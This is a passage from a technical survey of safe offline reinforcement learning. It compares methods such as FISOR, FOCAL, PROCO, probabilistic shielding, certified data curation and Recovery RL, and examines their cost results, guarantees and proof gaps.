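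LexiSafe, a method from February 2026, uses a lexicographic order, in which reward matters only between options that are equally safe. Two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so in practice such a rule needs a tolerance, whose size determines how much safety the policy gives up for reward.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, the most direct successor to FISOR. FOCAL keeps FISOR's critics but drops its exponential weights. With a weight of exp(3 × Aᵣ), overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, so a few overestimated actions can dominate training. FISOR caps the weights, but all actions that reach the cap then get the same weight.

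FOCAL instead shifts each action slightly to raise the reward critic's estimate in feasible states, or to lower estimated danger in infeasible ones. A penalty keeps the result near the logged action. At run time, the policy generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive Q_h, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the least dangerous candidate. It also samples more typical actions as the state approaches the boundary.

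The FOCAL experiments used FISOR's budgets on a slightly different set of 26 tasks, without the two pushing tasks. The table gives average normalised reward and cost:

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 15 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 |

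LSPC stayed within the looser cost limits of its original tests on all 28 tasks but exceeded these stricter limits on 11 of 26. FOCAL recovered much of the reward that FISOR had lost, except in driving, where its cost was higher and its reward was no better. FOCAL was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of the walking robot, compared with about 18 for FISOR's diffusion model.

The averages again hide some failures. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three trained policies, with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three must have had a cost of nearly twice the budget.

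The FOCAL experiments also include a rare direct test of the boundary, which examined steps that came before a violation in the same episode on three tasks. The critic had classified the chosen action as feasible on 12.5% of these steps in CarCircle, 22.1% in AntCircle and 25.7% in DroneRun. Some of these labels may have been correct, since a later mistake can cause a violation from a feasible state. Even so, a policy that relies on this critic will sometimes cross the boundary while the critic still classifies its actions as feasible.

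### When the log contains few violations

Like a cost critic, a reachability critic cannot learn which states are dangerous from a log that contains no violations. It rates every state as feasible, including those from which a crash is certain. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* gives the example of a person who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The log ends in a state that is safe but already infeasible, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a harmless one.

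FOCAL's measured cost remained zero in three speed-limit tasks when it was trained on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost. Its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for the ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 for the hopper, but hardly changed for the half-cheetah. The shortage of violations was only moderate, because the retained episodes still had an average cost of between 10 and 19. The 449 ant episodes alone contained about 4,700 cost units, and a learner with that many examples can still locate the boundary.

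The results are very different when no violations remain in the log. The PROCO paper removed all unsafe samples from 17 SafetyGymnasium logs and trained FISOR on the rest. FISOR's average reward was 0.50, but its average cost was 10.7 times the budget of 10, and it exceeded the budget on every task. Ordinary behaviour cloning also exceeded the budget on every task, but its average cost was lower, at 4.4 times the budget. Without unsafe examples to learn from, FISOR was less safe than behaviour cloning because it also sought reward.

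### Writing the danger down

PROCO replaces the missing violations with written knowledge and simulation. It works as follows:

1. A large language model receives a description of the task, a description of the safety constraint, and an instruction to be cautious. It writes a cost function, a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe. The program should also mark states close to the forbidden ones.
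2. The program must recognise all of up to 100 real unsafe samples, kept aside for this check, and must mark an acceptable share of the safe log as unsafe. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
3. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates short continuations with some random noise in the actions, and keeps those that contain a violation.
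4. The reachability critic learns from the log and the simulated violations together. For a simulated step, it uses the worst next state that any of the networks predicts.

The reward critic and the policy still learn only from real records. Using all the simulated data for every part of training kept the policy safe but greatly reduced its reward.

The program's extra caution also makes the simulation easier. If the forbidden zone effectively starts earlier, a car that can no longer avoid it reaches it in fewer steps, so prediction errors have less time to build up. Longer simulations made the navigation policies somewhat less safe, which supports this reasoning.

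On the 17 logs without violations, PROCO reduced FISOR's average cost from 10.7 to 0.60 times the budget and kept it within the budget on 15 tasks. PROCO also raised the number of tasks within budget from 2 to 8 for LSPC and from 1 to 12 for CAPS, a method that switches between policies.

As FISOR's violations fell, its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. On six tasks the reward was at most 0.05, so some of these policies are safe mainly because they do very little. On the half-cheetah, FISOR with PROCO earned 0.48, compared with 0.89 for FISOR trained on the full log in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Written knowledge can evidently replace recorded violations in making a policy cautious, but it shows less precisely where a violation becomes unavoidable.

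The test was also easier than many real cases. The researchers made the logs by deleting unsafe samples from DSRL data, so the logs probably still contain many states from just before a violation. A careful operator's log would contain few such states, so the simulation would have to start much further from the danger.

### If the model or the description is wrong

A small error in the learned model can make the critic mark infeasible states as feasible. If the model predicts that the car slows by 6 metres per second every second instead of 5, the predicted stopping distance from 20 metres per second is 33 metres instead of 40, and the critic would get the states between those distances wrong. A cautious cost function that forbids the last 10 metres before the lorry would compensate for this. At 30 metres per second, however, the true stopping distance is 90 metres and the predicted one is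 75, so the same margin would be 5 metres too short.

Using the worst prediction of several networks helps only if at least one of them is pessimistic enough. All of them learn from the same log, so deleting its unsafe samples leaves every network without transitions into forbidden states. The networks then have to extrapolate where accuracy matters most. Extrapolation may be easy if the forbidden zone is a line painted on the floor, but not if it is a sheet of ice, because ice changes the dynamics.

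PROCO's theory does not remove the problem. One theorem shows that infeasible states get positive values, but it assumes that the true next state is always among the predicted ones, which the PROCO researchers acknowledge is rarely true. A second theorem allows for an inaccurate model and subtracts an error proportional to δ, an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted next states. However, the standard way to convert that divergence into a difference in average danger gives √(δ/2), which is five times δ when δ = 0.02.

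Another theorem states that adding PROCO never makes the safety estimate worse, regardless of the model's errors. The result is trivial for a log without violations, because the original method already gives every logged state the lowest possible danger.

Errors in the written description are harder to detect. If it mentions cars but not cyclists, the program may treat a collision with a cyclist as safe, and simulation will never produce a warning. Checking the program against the 100 unsafe samples offers some protection, and PROCO was much less safe without this check. But a program that misses 3% of violations would still pass about one time in 20 with 100 random samples. If 1% of all violations involved cyclists, the chance that none of the samples did would be 37%.

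Policies trained with cost functions from o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well, while policies trained with cost functions from DeepSeek R1 were less safe. All the tasks were simulated, with constraints that a few sentences can describe completely. Rules such as "drive considerately near a school" would be much harder to turn into a program, and nobody could tell from a log without violations what the program had left out.

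## What can be guaranteed before the policy is deployed?

A guarantee can apply to the training data, the policy's estimated cost or its true cost. Cloning only the safe episodes guarantees that no training episode exceeds the budget, and CPQ's safety theorem limits the policy's estimated cost. Neither guarantee limits the true cost, and only such a limit protects people on the road. On DSRL, both methods sometimes produced policies that exceeded the budget.

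### Bounding the true cost from the log

High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses episodes from other policies to bound a new policy's true performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a floor that the expected return exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They weight each logged episode by how much more likely the new policy π was to produce it than the behaviour policy πβ:

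w = product over all steps of π(aₜ | sₜ) / πβ(aₜ | sₜ)

The average weighted return is correct on average if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes. Unlike fitted Q evaluation, this method needs no learned value function, but its weights can vary enormously. Suppose the logged driver pulled out without a gap at half of all junctions, deciding at random each time. The variance of w then depends on the new policy and the number of junctions per episode:

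| How often the new policy pulls out | 1 junction | 20 junctions | 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 142,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| never | 1 | 1,050,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The estimate for the policy that never pulls out depends only on episodes in which the logged driver waited at every junction. With 20 junctions, about one episode in a million qualifies, and each of these has a weight of about a million. The bound therefore widens as the policy differs more from the logged behaviour and as episodes get longer. At 1,000 decisions, the length of a DSRL drive, even the 40% policy's weights have a variance of about 10¹⁷.

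A variance estimate computed from the log may be too low. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance is 73,000 for 32 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear.

Thomas and colleagues tested their lower bound on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, using 100,000 episodes of at most 20 steps and returns scaled from 0 to 1. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the returns cannot be negative. Their method caps the weighted returns and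 gave a lower bound of 0.154, which remains valid because capping can only lower the average.

Checking a policy against a cost budget requires an upper bound on its expected cost rather than a lower bound, so underestimates are dangerous. If the new policy always takes an action that never appears in the log, every importance weight is zero and so is the estimated cost. This can be avoided by computing a lower bound on the expected difference between the maximum possible cost and the actual cost. If the maximum is 50 and the lower bound on the difference is 35, the expected cost is at most 15 with the same confidence. If the log lacks the necessary actions, the lower bound falls to zero and the upper bound on cost rises to 50, which is correct but doesn't help show that the policy meets the budget.

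Guaranteeing that a new policy is better can require a lot of data, even when episodes are short. In a simulator built from a company's website records, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million episodes of 20 steps to show with 95% confidence that a new advertising policy was better than the old one. By comparison, a DSRL driving log has 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same researchers, uses such bounds to choose policies, so that the probability of returning one whose performance is below a chosen minimum is at most δ. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies a similar approach to operating flexible bus routes and certifies whether to deploy a policy by comparing it with a baseline. A policy that beats a baseline on reward may still exceed a separate cost budget.

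Approximate bounds need less data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so practitioners use normal approximations. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples the log and fits a model of the environment to each sample, and it needed far less data in its tests. Neither approach can account for a rare collision that is missing from the log, because it will be missing from every resample too.

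The exponential variance is partly a weakness of importance weighting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a moderately large log of random behaviour can contain enough information to evaluate any policy, even when importance weights fail. Weighting states and actions separately, as COptiDICE does, avoids the long product. However, *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) warns that generic methods generally have exponential variance when the recorded state omits something that affects the future. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) derives bounds for logs from an unknown mixture of policies, but must restrict the value function to a chosen family. In September 2026, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* still called high-confidence evaluation "relatively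 underdeveloped".

### Removing risky actions before training

A shield restricts which actions a policy may choose. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds one from a log. Here a violation is a visit to a forbidden state. The transition probabilities come from the log, but the user must supply the forbidden states, the target states, and a map of which transitions are possible.

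For each possible transition, the method estimates a probability and adds a margin on both sides:

margin = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N))

N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. The user chooses a total error probability δ, which the method divides equally among all transitions to get δ_T. Suppose δ = 0.1, there are 100 transitions, and 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts to edge out at the junction ended in a collision. The observed rate is 1% and the margin is 6.2 percentage points, so the collision probability could be as high as 7.2%. With 100 collisions in 10,000 attempts, the upper limit would be 2.9%.

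For every action, the method then calculates the probability of reaching a target without first entering a forbidden state, assuming the least favourable transition probabilities within the margins and the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield allows only actions for which this probability is above 1 − θ. With θ = 5%, it would block edging out with the smaller log and allow it with the larger one.

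According to the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action has a true risk of at most θ if the safest actions follow it. The policy may choose other actions, so its total risk can exceed θ. Suppose each of ten junctions offers one action with a 19% risk of collision and another with no risk. With θ = 20%, an accurate shield allows both every time, and a policy that always takes the risky one collides on 88% of trips. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk, but they overstate the result when they claim in their abstract to guarantee a safe policy. The interval model could provide a stronger guarantee if they also used it to calculate the finished policy's worst-case risk.

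The proof also has a gap, because Hoeffding's inequality justifies a margin around the observed frequency, but the method centres the margin on a Bayesian estimate. That estimate adds imaginary observations to every outcome. If an action has ten possible outcomes with nine imaginary observations each, and all 100 real records are collisions, the estimated collision probability is only 57%. With δ_T at one in a million, the margin is 27 percentage points, so the interval excludes a true probability close to 100%. Centring the margin on the observed frequency would repair the proof.

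Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two methods for improving an existing policy and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The tasks were randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a simplified Pacman game. With small logs, the shielded versions generally earned higher average and worst-case rewards. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions usually performed about equally.

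These results support shielding as a way to avoid bad policies, but they are weak evidence for the stated risk limits, because the researchers inferred safety from rewards. The theorem also assumes that every state has an action that passes. Where none does, the method allows the least risky action and any that are nearly as safe. With Pacman's 117,649 states and four actions, and θ = 1%, an action that could lead straight into a ghost would need at least 80,000 records to pass, even with no recorded collisions. The Pacman shield therefore probably relied heavily on this fallback. The driving logs have continuous states, which would first have to be reduced to a finite set.

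### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) offers a more modest guarantee that at most a chosen share of the episodes selected for training exceed the budget. Its method is for cases where nobody can write a reliable cost function, but people can tell which of two short clips looks safer and whether an episode exceeded its budget.

It starts with 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. A network learns a value V(s) for each state, so that the clip with the higher total value is more likely to be the safer one:

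P(clip A is safer than clip B) = 1 / (1 + exp(total V of B − total V of A))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip is safer with probability 73%. An episode's score is the average V of its states. The method then draws 200 episodes at random from the log and checks whether each one exceeded the budget.

The first test covers the 15% of episodes with the highest scores, which should include about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. It calculates the probability that so few of these labelled episodes, or fewer, would be over budget if more than a share α of the whole group were over budget. The hypergeometric distribution gives this probability exactly because the labelled episodes are a random sample without replacement from a finite log. The group passes if the probability is at most δ.

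Haroon and Fleming use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. With 30 labels, a group passes if at most four episodes are over budget, since a group that was 25% unsafe would produce four or fewer only about 10% of the time. This standard is strict enough that a group with 15% unsafe episodes, well within the limit, would pass only about half the time.

If the top 15% pass, the method tests the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last group that passed. Repeating the test does not increase the error rate, because a false certificate is possible only if the first group with too many unsafe episodes passes, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds as long as the scores are fixed before the 200 episodes are drawn.

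If the first group fails, the method returns a cautious selection and labels it as uncertified. The size of this selection is a lower confidence limit on the share of safe episodes in the log. Behaviour cloning produces the policy whether or not the selection is certified.

The method certified four of fifteen DSRL tasks, while its policies met the budget on twelve. Cloning every truly safe episode also met the budget on twelve but needed a label for every episode. To see how much the certificates depend on the draw, Haroon and Fleming repeated the sampling thousands of times. The table shows six tasks:

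| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Certificates that were wrong | Policy cost / budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% | 9 / 25 |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0% | 1 / 20 |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% | 8 / 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% | 3 / 20 |
| Swimmer | 10% | 3% | 59 / 20 |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% | 21 / 25 |

On PointGoal2, no tested group met the 25% limit, so every certificate was wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the probability of issuing a false certificate by δ. The probability that an issued certificate is false can be higher, up to δ divided by the certification rate. Based on the certification rates, one draw for each of the fifteen tasks would probably yield about two certificates on average, so four is more than expected.

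A certificate for the selected data does not guarantee that a policy cloned from it will be safe. In Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes exceeded the cost limit, but the cloned policies' average cost was almost three times that limit.

On certified tasks, the method in the main comparison also discards the lower-reward half of the selection. The guarantee does not apply to the remaining half. If 25% of the selected episodes are unsafe and all of them are in the higher-reward half, then half of the remaining episodes are unsafe. In these experiments, the policies still stayed within the budget.

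Training another learner on a certified selection can also lower its costs. The Constrained Decision Transformer, trained on the full logs, had costs of about 37 on both CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, against a budget of 25. Training it on the certified selections instead lowered its costs to 7 and 5, but also lowered its rewards, from 26 to 7.5 and from 20 to 5.

The clip comparisons and episode labels all came from the benchmark's cost function rather than from people, and the researchers also used total costs to choose clips from the safest and least safe quarters of each log. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works with human judgements. The clip comparisons may not be essential, since a classifier trained on the 200 episode labels alone met the budget on eleven tasks. But training used all 200 labels, so issuing a certificate would require new ones.

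### Why whole episodes worked better than single steps

Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting each logged step separately, with larger weights for steps that appeared to make the situation safer. They calculated the weights from their learned values and from the benchmark's exact costs. Even with exact costs, which should have favoured this approach, the policies exceeded the budget on seven of nine tasks when the weights used the immediate cost, and on eight when they used the discounted future cost. When whole episodes were selected instead, the policies met the budget on eight of the nine tasks.

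| Task | Budget | Steps weighted by exact immediate cost | Steps weighted by exact future cost | Whole episodes selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 235 | 297 | 3 |
| Ant | 20 | 169 | 251 | 1 |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 38 | 36 | 19 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 84 | 74 | 21 |

Cloning only the safe episodes can give a much safer policy than cloning all episodes with more weight on safe actions. In one example, every step along a corridor offers a safe and a risky action. One in five logged episodes is safe throughout, and in the others the driver acts safely 70% of the time, so 76% of all logged actions are safe. If safe actions get 20 times the weight of risky ones, the cloned policy acts safely on 98.4% of steps. It completes ten steps safely 86% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in six million attempts. Cloning only the episodes that are safe throughout gives a policy that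 is always safe.

The example shows that limited weights fail in long episodes, and Haroon and Fleming limited their weights to 20. But the broader claim that weighting steps cannot produce safe episodes, even with exact values, is too strong. Weighting single steps would also produce a perfectly safe policy if the risky actions had a weight of zero. FISOR, which uses such zero weights in feasible states, stayed within its budgets on DSRL.

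Still, cutting out the costly parts of episodes is not enough. Policies cloned only from short segments that were truly safe met the budget on two of fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for policies cloned from whole safe episodes. Filtering short segments may keep a dangerous approach that has not yet incurred any cost, whereas a whole safe episode also includes the early braking.

### What trial runs add

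After training, researchers can run the policy and count its violations. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the probability of no violations in 100 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so after 100 runs without a violation, researchers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. This test works for either kind of violation and needs no assumptions about critics or log coverage.

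But trial runs also deploy the policy. If the true violation rate is 3% and a violation is a collision on a public road, the researchers should expect three collisions in 100 runs. They can avoid this by using a simulator, but the result then applies to the simulator, not necessarily to the road.

Showing that the average cost is within a budget takes more runs, because a rare run could have an extremely high cost. In the bound that Haroon and Fleming use, part of the allowance for such runs is 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)), where b is the highest possible cost and n is the number of runs. With b = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this term is 71 cost units after 100 runs, so the bound would exceed a budget of 25 even if every run had zero cost. The term falls to 3.5 after 2,000 runs.

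Each policy was tested in 2,000 simulated runs. On ten of the fifteen tasks, these tests confirmed that the average cost was within budget for all five policies trained on the task. One of those tasks was CarGoal2, where the average cost was 17.3 per run, so testing a single policy incurred about 35,000 cost units.

Running the policies also exposed failures that were not apparent from the training data. On PointCircle1, with a cost budget of 25, three of the five policies had costs between 4.7 and 7.3 per episode, but the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Across all fifteen tasks, the size of the selection and its share of unsafe episodes were too weakly related to the policy's cost to identify a bad policy before running it.

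## Can a risk critic trained on logged violations steer an agent back to safety?

Trial runs expose an unsafe policy only after it has done harm. Another approach is to check each action just before the agent takes it and replace the dangerous ones. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the agent two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is high and tries to lower it. A violation here is a visit to a forbidden state, which ends the episode. The agent first learns about danger from a log and then learns its task by trial and error, and the aim is to limit violations during that second stage.

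### Estimating the chance of a violation

The decision to take over depends on a risk critic, which Thananjeyan and colleagues adapted from the "safety critic" that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to be Safe*. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) ends the calculation at the first violation, so the risk never exceeds 1, whereas a cost critic would keep adding costs after that violation. With γ_risk = 0.9, an action that always leads to a violation two steps later has a risk of 0.81. If the violation happens only half the time, the risk is about 0.41.

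The risk estimate also depends on what the agent does next. In data from an unsafe policy, even a safe action looks dangerous because unsafe ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes from a policy that already rejects actions above a risk limit. On a new task, the agent samples several actions and discards those above the limit. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. A simulated four-legged robot trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4 with this method. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic.

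They also offer a proof that risk stays below the limit throughout learning on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that its data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. They list unfamiliar actions as a problem for future work. The proof has another gap because it needs a critic for the current policy, but the algorithm keeps the critic fixed while the policy changes.

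Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a fall on the next step, and the old policy always acted safely afterwards. With γ_risk = 0.9, the old critic estimates the risk as 0.09, below a limit of 0.2. A new policy that takes the same action at every step passes every check, but its true discounted risk is 0.47.

### How much warning the threshold gives

Recovery RL carries out the task policy's action if its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε, and otherwise lets the recovery policy act. The discount and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk = 0.9, a certain violation k steps ahead has a risk of 0.9ᵏ. This is 0.206 at 15 steps and 0.185 at 16, so a threshold of 0.2 flags the violation up to 15 steps ahead. If the critic estimates every risk at half its true value, the violation is flagged at most 8 steps ahead. Even an accurate critic gives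 less warning of uncertain violations, flagging one with a 30% chance of happening only three steps ahead.

Whether this is early enough depends on how long recovery takes. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose it makes five decisions per second, and its critic has learned from drives in which nobody braked. If the car starts braking fifteen steps before it would hit the lorry, it has three seconds' travel, or 60 metres, and stops with 20 metres to spare. If it starts eight steps before, it has only 32 metres and hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second, still braking fully.

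Raising the discount gives more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value spreads the estimated risk over so many states that the critic can hardly tell safe ones from unsafe ones. Their own settings imply quite short warnings:

| Task | γ_risk | ε | Steps of warning before a certain violation | Steps if the critic halves every risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
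| Object extraction, recovery without planning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Object extraction, recovery by planning | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | 2 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | 3 |

### Learning from deliberate collisions

Before the agent attempts its task, Recovery RL trains the risk critic and the recovery policy on a log that contains violations. The log doesn't have to show the task being done. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For object extraction, where a gripper must lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close. This gave 20,000 transitions, 363 of them violations.

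Learning then continues online, and at each step the agent updates the critic with the action it actually took. The critic estimates the risk of the two policies combined, and these updates keep that estimate in line with the agent's current behaviour, which would not happen if the critic were fixed.

Recovery RL deliberately alters the record from which the task policy learns. Suppose the task policy proposes pulling out at the junction, but the recovery policy waits instead and earns a reward of 3. If the record credited that reward to waiting, the task policy would learn nothing about pulling out and might propose it forever. Recovery RL therefore relabels the action, crediting the reward to pulling out. This makes the recovery policy part of the task policy's environment, and pulling out no longer earns more than waiting.

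Relabelling also means that the task policy learns only that pulling out brings no advantage, not that it is dangerous. If someone removed the recovery policy after training, the task policy might still pull out.

### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Three are two-dimensional navigation tasks, one is a maze that the agent sees only through images, and two are object extraction tasks, one with a second arm moving through the workspace. They also ran three seeds on a surgical robot, which had to use camera images to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles.

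The main measure is (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), counted over all of online training. On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in the simulations and three times better on the robot. Four of the five other safe methods in the simulations used the same pretrained risk critic but trained a single policy to pursue reward and safety together, so the comparison is good evidence for separating the two aims, at least in these tasks. The robot experiments compared Recovery RL only with a Lagrangian method and one that ignored safety.

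The ratio can mislead on its own. Ten successes without a violation score 11, while a hundred successes with nine violations score 10.1. On object extraction with the moving arm, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method. The ratio also leaves out violations in the logged data, such as those in 649 of the surgical robot's 6,000 logged transitions.

On object extraction, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing pretraining made the results much worse. Removing online updates did much less harm, perhaps because the deliberate collisions already covered most of the dangers in this small task. Without relabelling, the agent hardly ever lifted the block. The method worked nearly as well with 1,000 logged transitions as with 20,000. If violations were equally common in both logs, the smaller one contained only about 18.

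### Violations despite a warning

For each violation, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control:

| Task | Recovery without planning | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object extraction with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

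In most of these tasks, then, the critic predicted the violation but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. The researchers suggest that the system could call a human supervisor in such cases. That would help only if the warning came early enough, and the table does not show whether it did. If the recovery policy takes over one step before a collision, the collision still counts as that policy's failure, as it would for the car that starts braking at 32 metres. On the surgical robot, however, the critic missed every violation.

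Some recoveries probably fail because the critic makes extrapolation errors on actions missing from the log. The simpler recovery policy is a network trained to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose a car is skidding and the logged responses have risks of 0.5 and 0.6. If the critic wrongly assigns a risk of 0.1 to an unlogged response whose true risk is 0.9, the recovery policy will choose that response. Nothing checks this choice, because the threshold applies only to the task policy's actions.

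Recovery RL offers some protection by training two risk critics and using the higher estimate. Online experience can also correct a mistaken estimate, but only after the agent has tried the action. A stricter threshold does not solve the problem either. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate risk, yet failures still occurred with a threshold of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

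### Does planning make recovery more reliable?

The second kind of recovery policy in Recovery RL uses a learned model to predict where several sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence with the lowest total estimated risk. It did much better than the policy without planning on both object extraction tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning is less affected by the critic's errors. This is plausible, since an action with a wrongly low estimate may lead to states where the estimates are correctly high.

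It remains a hypothesis because the critic's errors were not measured in either version. The two versions also used different settings. On both object extraction tasks, the planner's discount and threshold gave two more steps of warning before a violation that was certain to happen, which could explain part of its advantage.

A later experiment shows that planning is not always better. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned simulated robot arms for a million steps. Their method, FARL, uses a learned model to predict failures over the next few steps. Its recovery policy learns offline from 120 demonstrations per task of how to get out of trouble. They then swapped in either Recovery RL's critic or a planner. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure:

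| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both replacements raised the number of failures on every task, although the differences on the last task are smaller than FARL's standard deviation of 711. The results do not refute Thananjeyan and colleagues' explanation, because this planner searched for the highest reward among sequences it predicted to be safe and was compared with a policy trained on demonstrations. They suggest that good examples of recovery can help more than planning with an imperfect model. Even so, thousands of broken objects would be far too many outside a simulator.

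Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that recovery improves task performance. They assume that safe actions are on average better for the task than risky ones, and that the recovery policy usually picks a safe action. These assumptions don't guarantee an improvement, because the policy might consistently pick a particularly unhelpful safe action, such as backing away.

### Recovery that takes over too often

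A safeguard can also fail by intervening too much. The task policy is poor at the start of training, so a critic that estimates risk under that policy will predict danger almost everywhere. The agent then rarely gets the experience needed to correct the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* addresses this with DEA-RRL, whose critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the recovery policy. An action therefore counts as dangerous only if recovery would probably fail after it.

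The paper proves that this keeps the agent in feasible states, where violations are still avoidable. The proof assumes an exact critic, an ideal recovery policy, a task without randomness and a threshold of γᴴ, where H is the longest possible time between entering an infeasible state and violating the constraint. For the braking car, H is about 20 steps, so with a discount γ of 0.9 the threshold would have to be about 0.12.

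A threshold of 0.2 would be too high for this critic, even if its estimates were perfect. At 39 metres the crash is already certain, but with full braking it happens about 17 steps later. This delay lowers the discounted risk to 0.17, so an action that takes the car there would fall below the threshold and be allowed.

The paper compared both methods with a learner without safeguards on five simulated navigation tasks. The log held 2 million transitions, half from an earlier learner and half from random actions. The table gives the final average reward and the number of violations during training:

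| Task | No safeguard | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 1,642 | 2.8 / 311 | 2.9 / 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 / 3,330 | 7.5 / 92 | 20.8 / 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 / 12,375 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 / 14,850 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 / 31,450 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

Recovery RL prevented most of the violations, but on four of the five tasks it lost more than half of the reward. The comparison may be a little unfair to Recovery RL, because the paper describes its critic as evaluating only the task policy. The critic in the original Recovery RL evaluates the task and recovery policies together, which should make it less cautious once recovery works.

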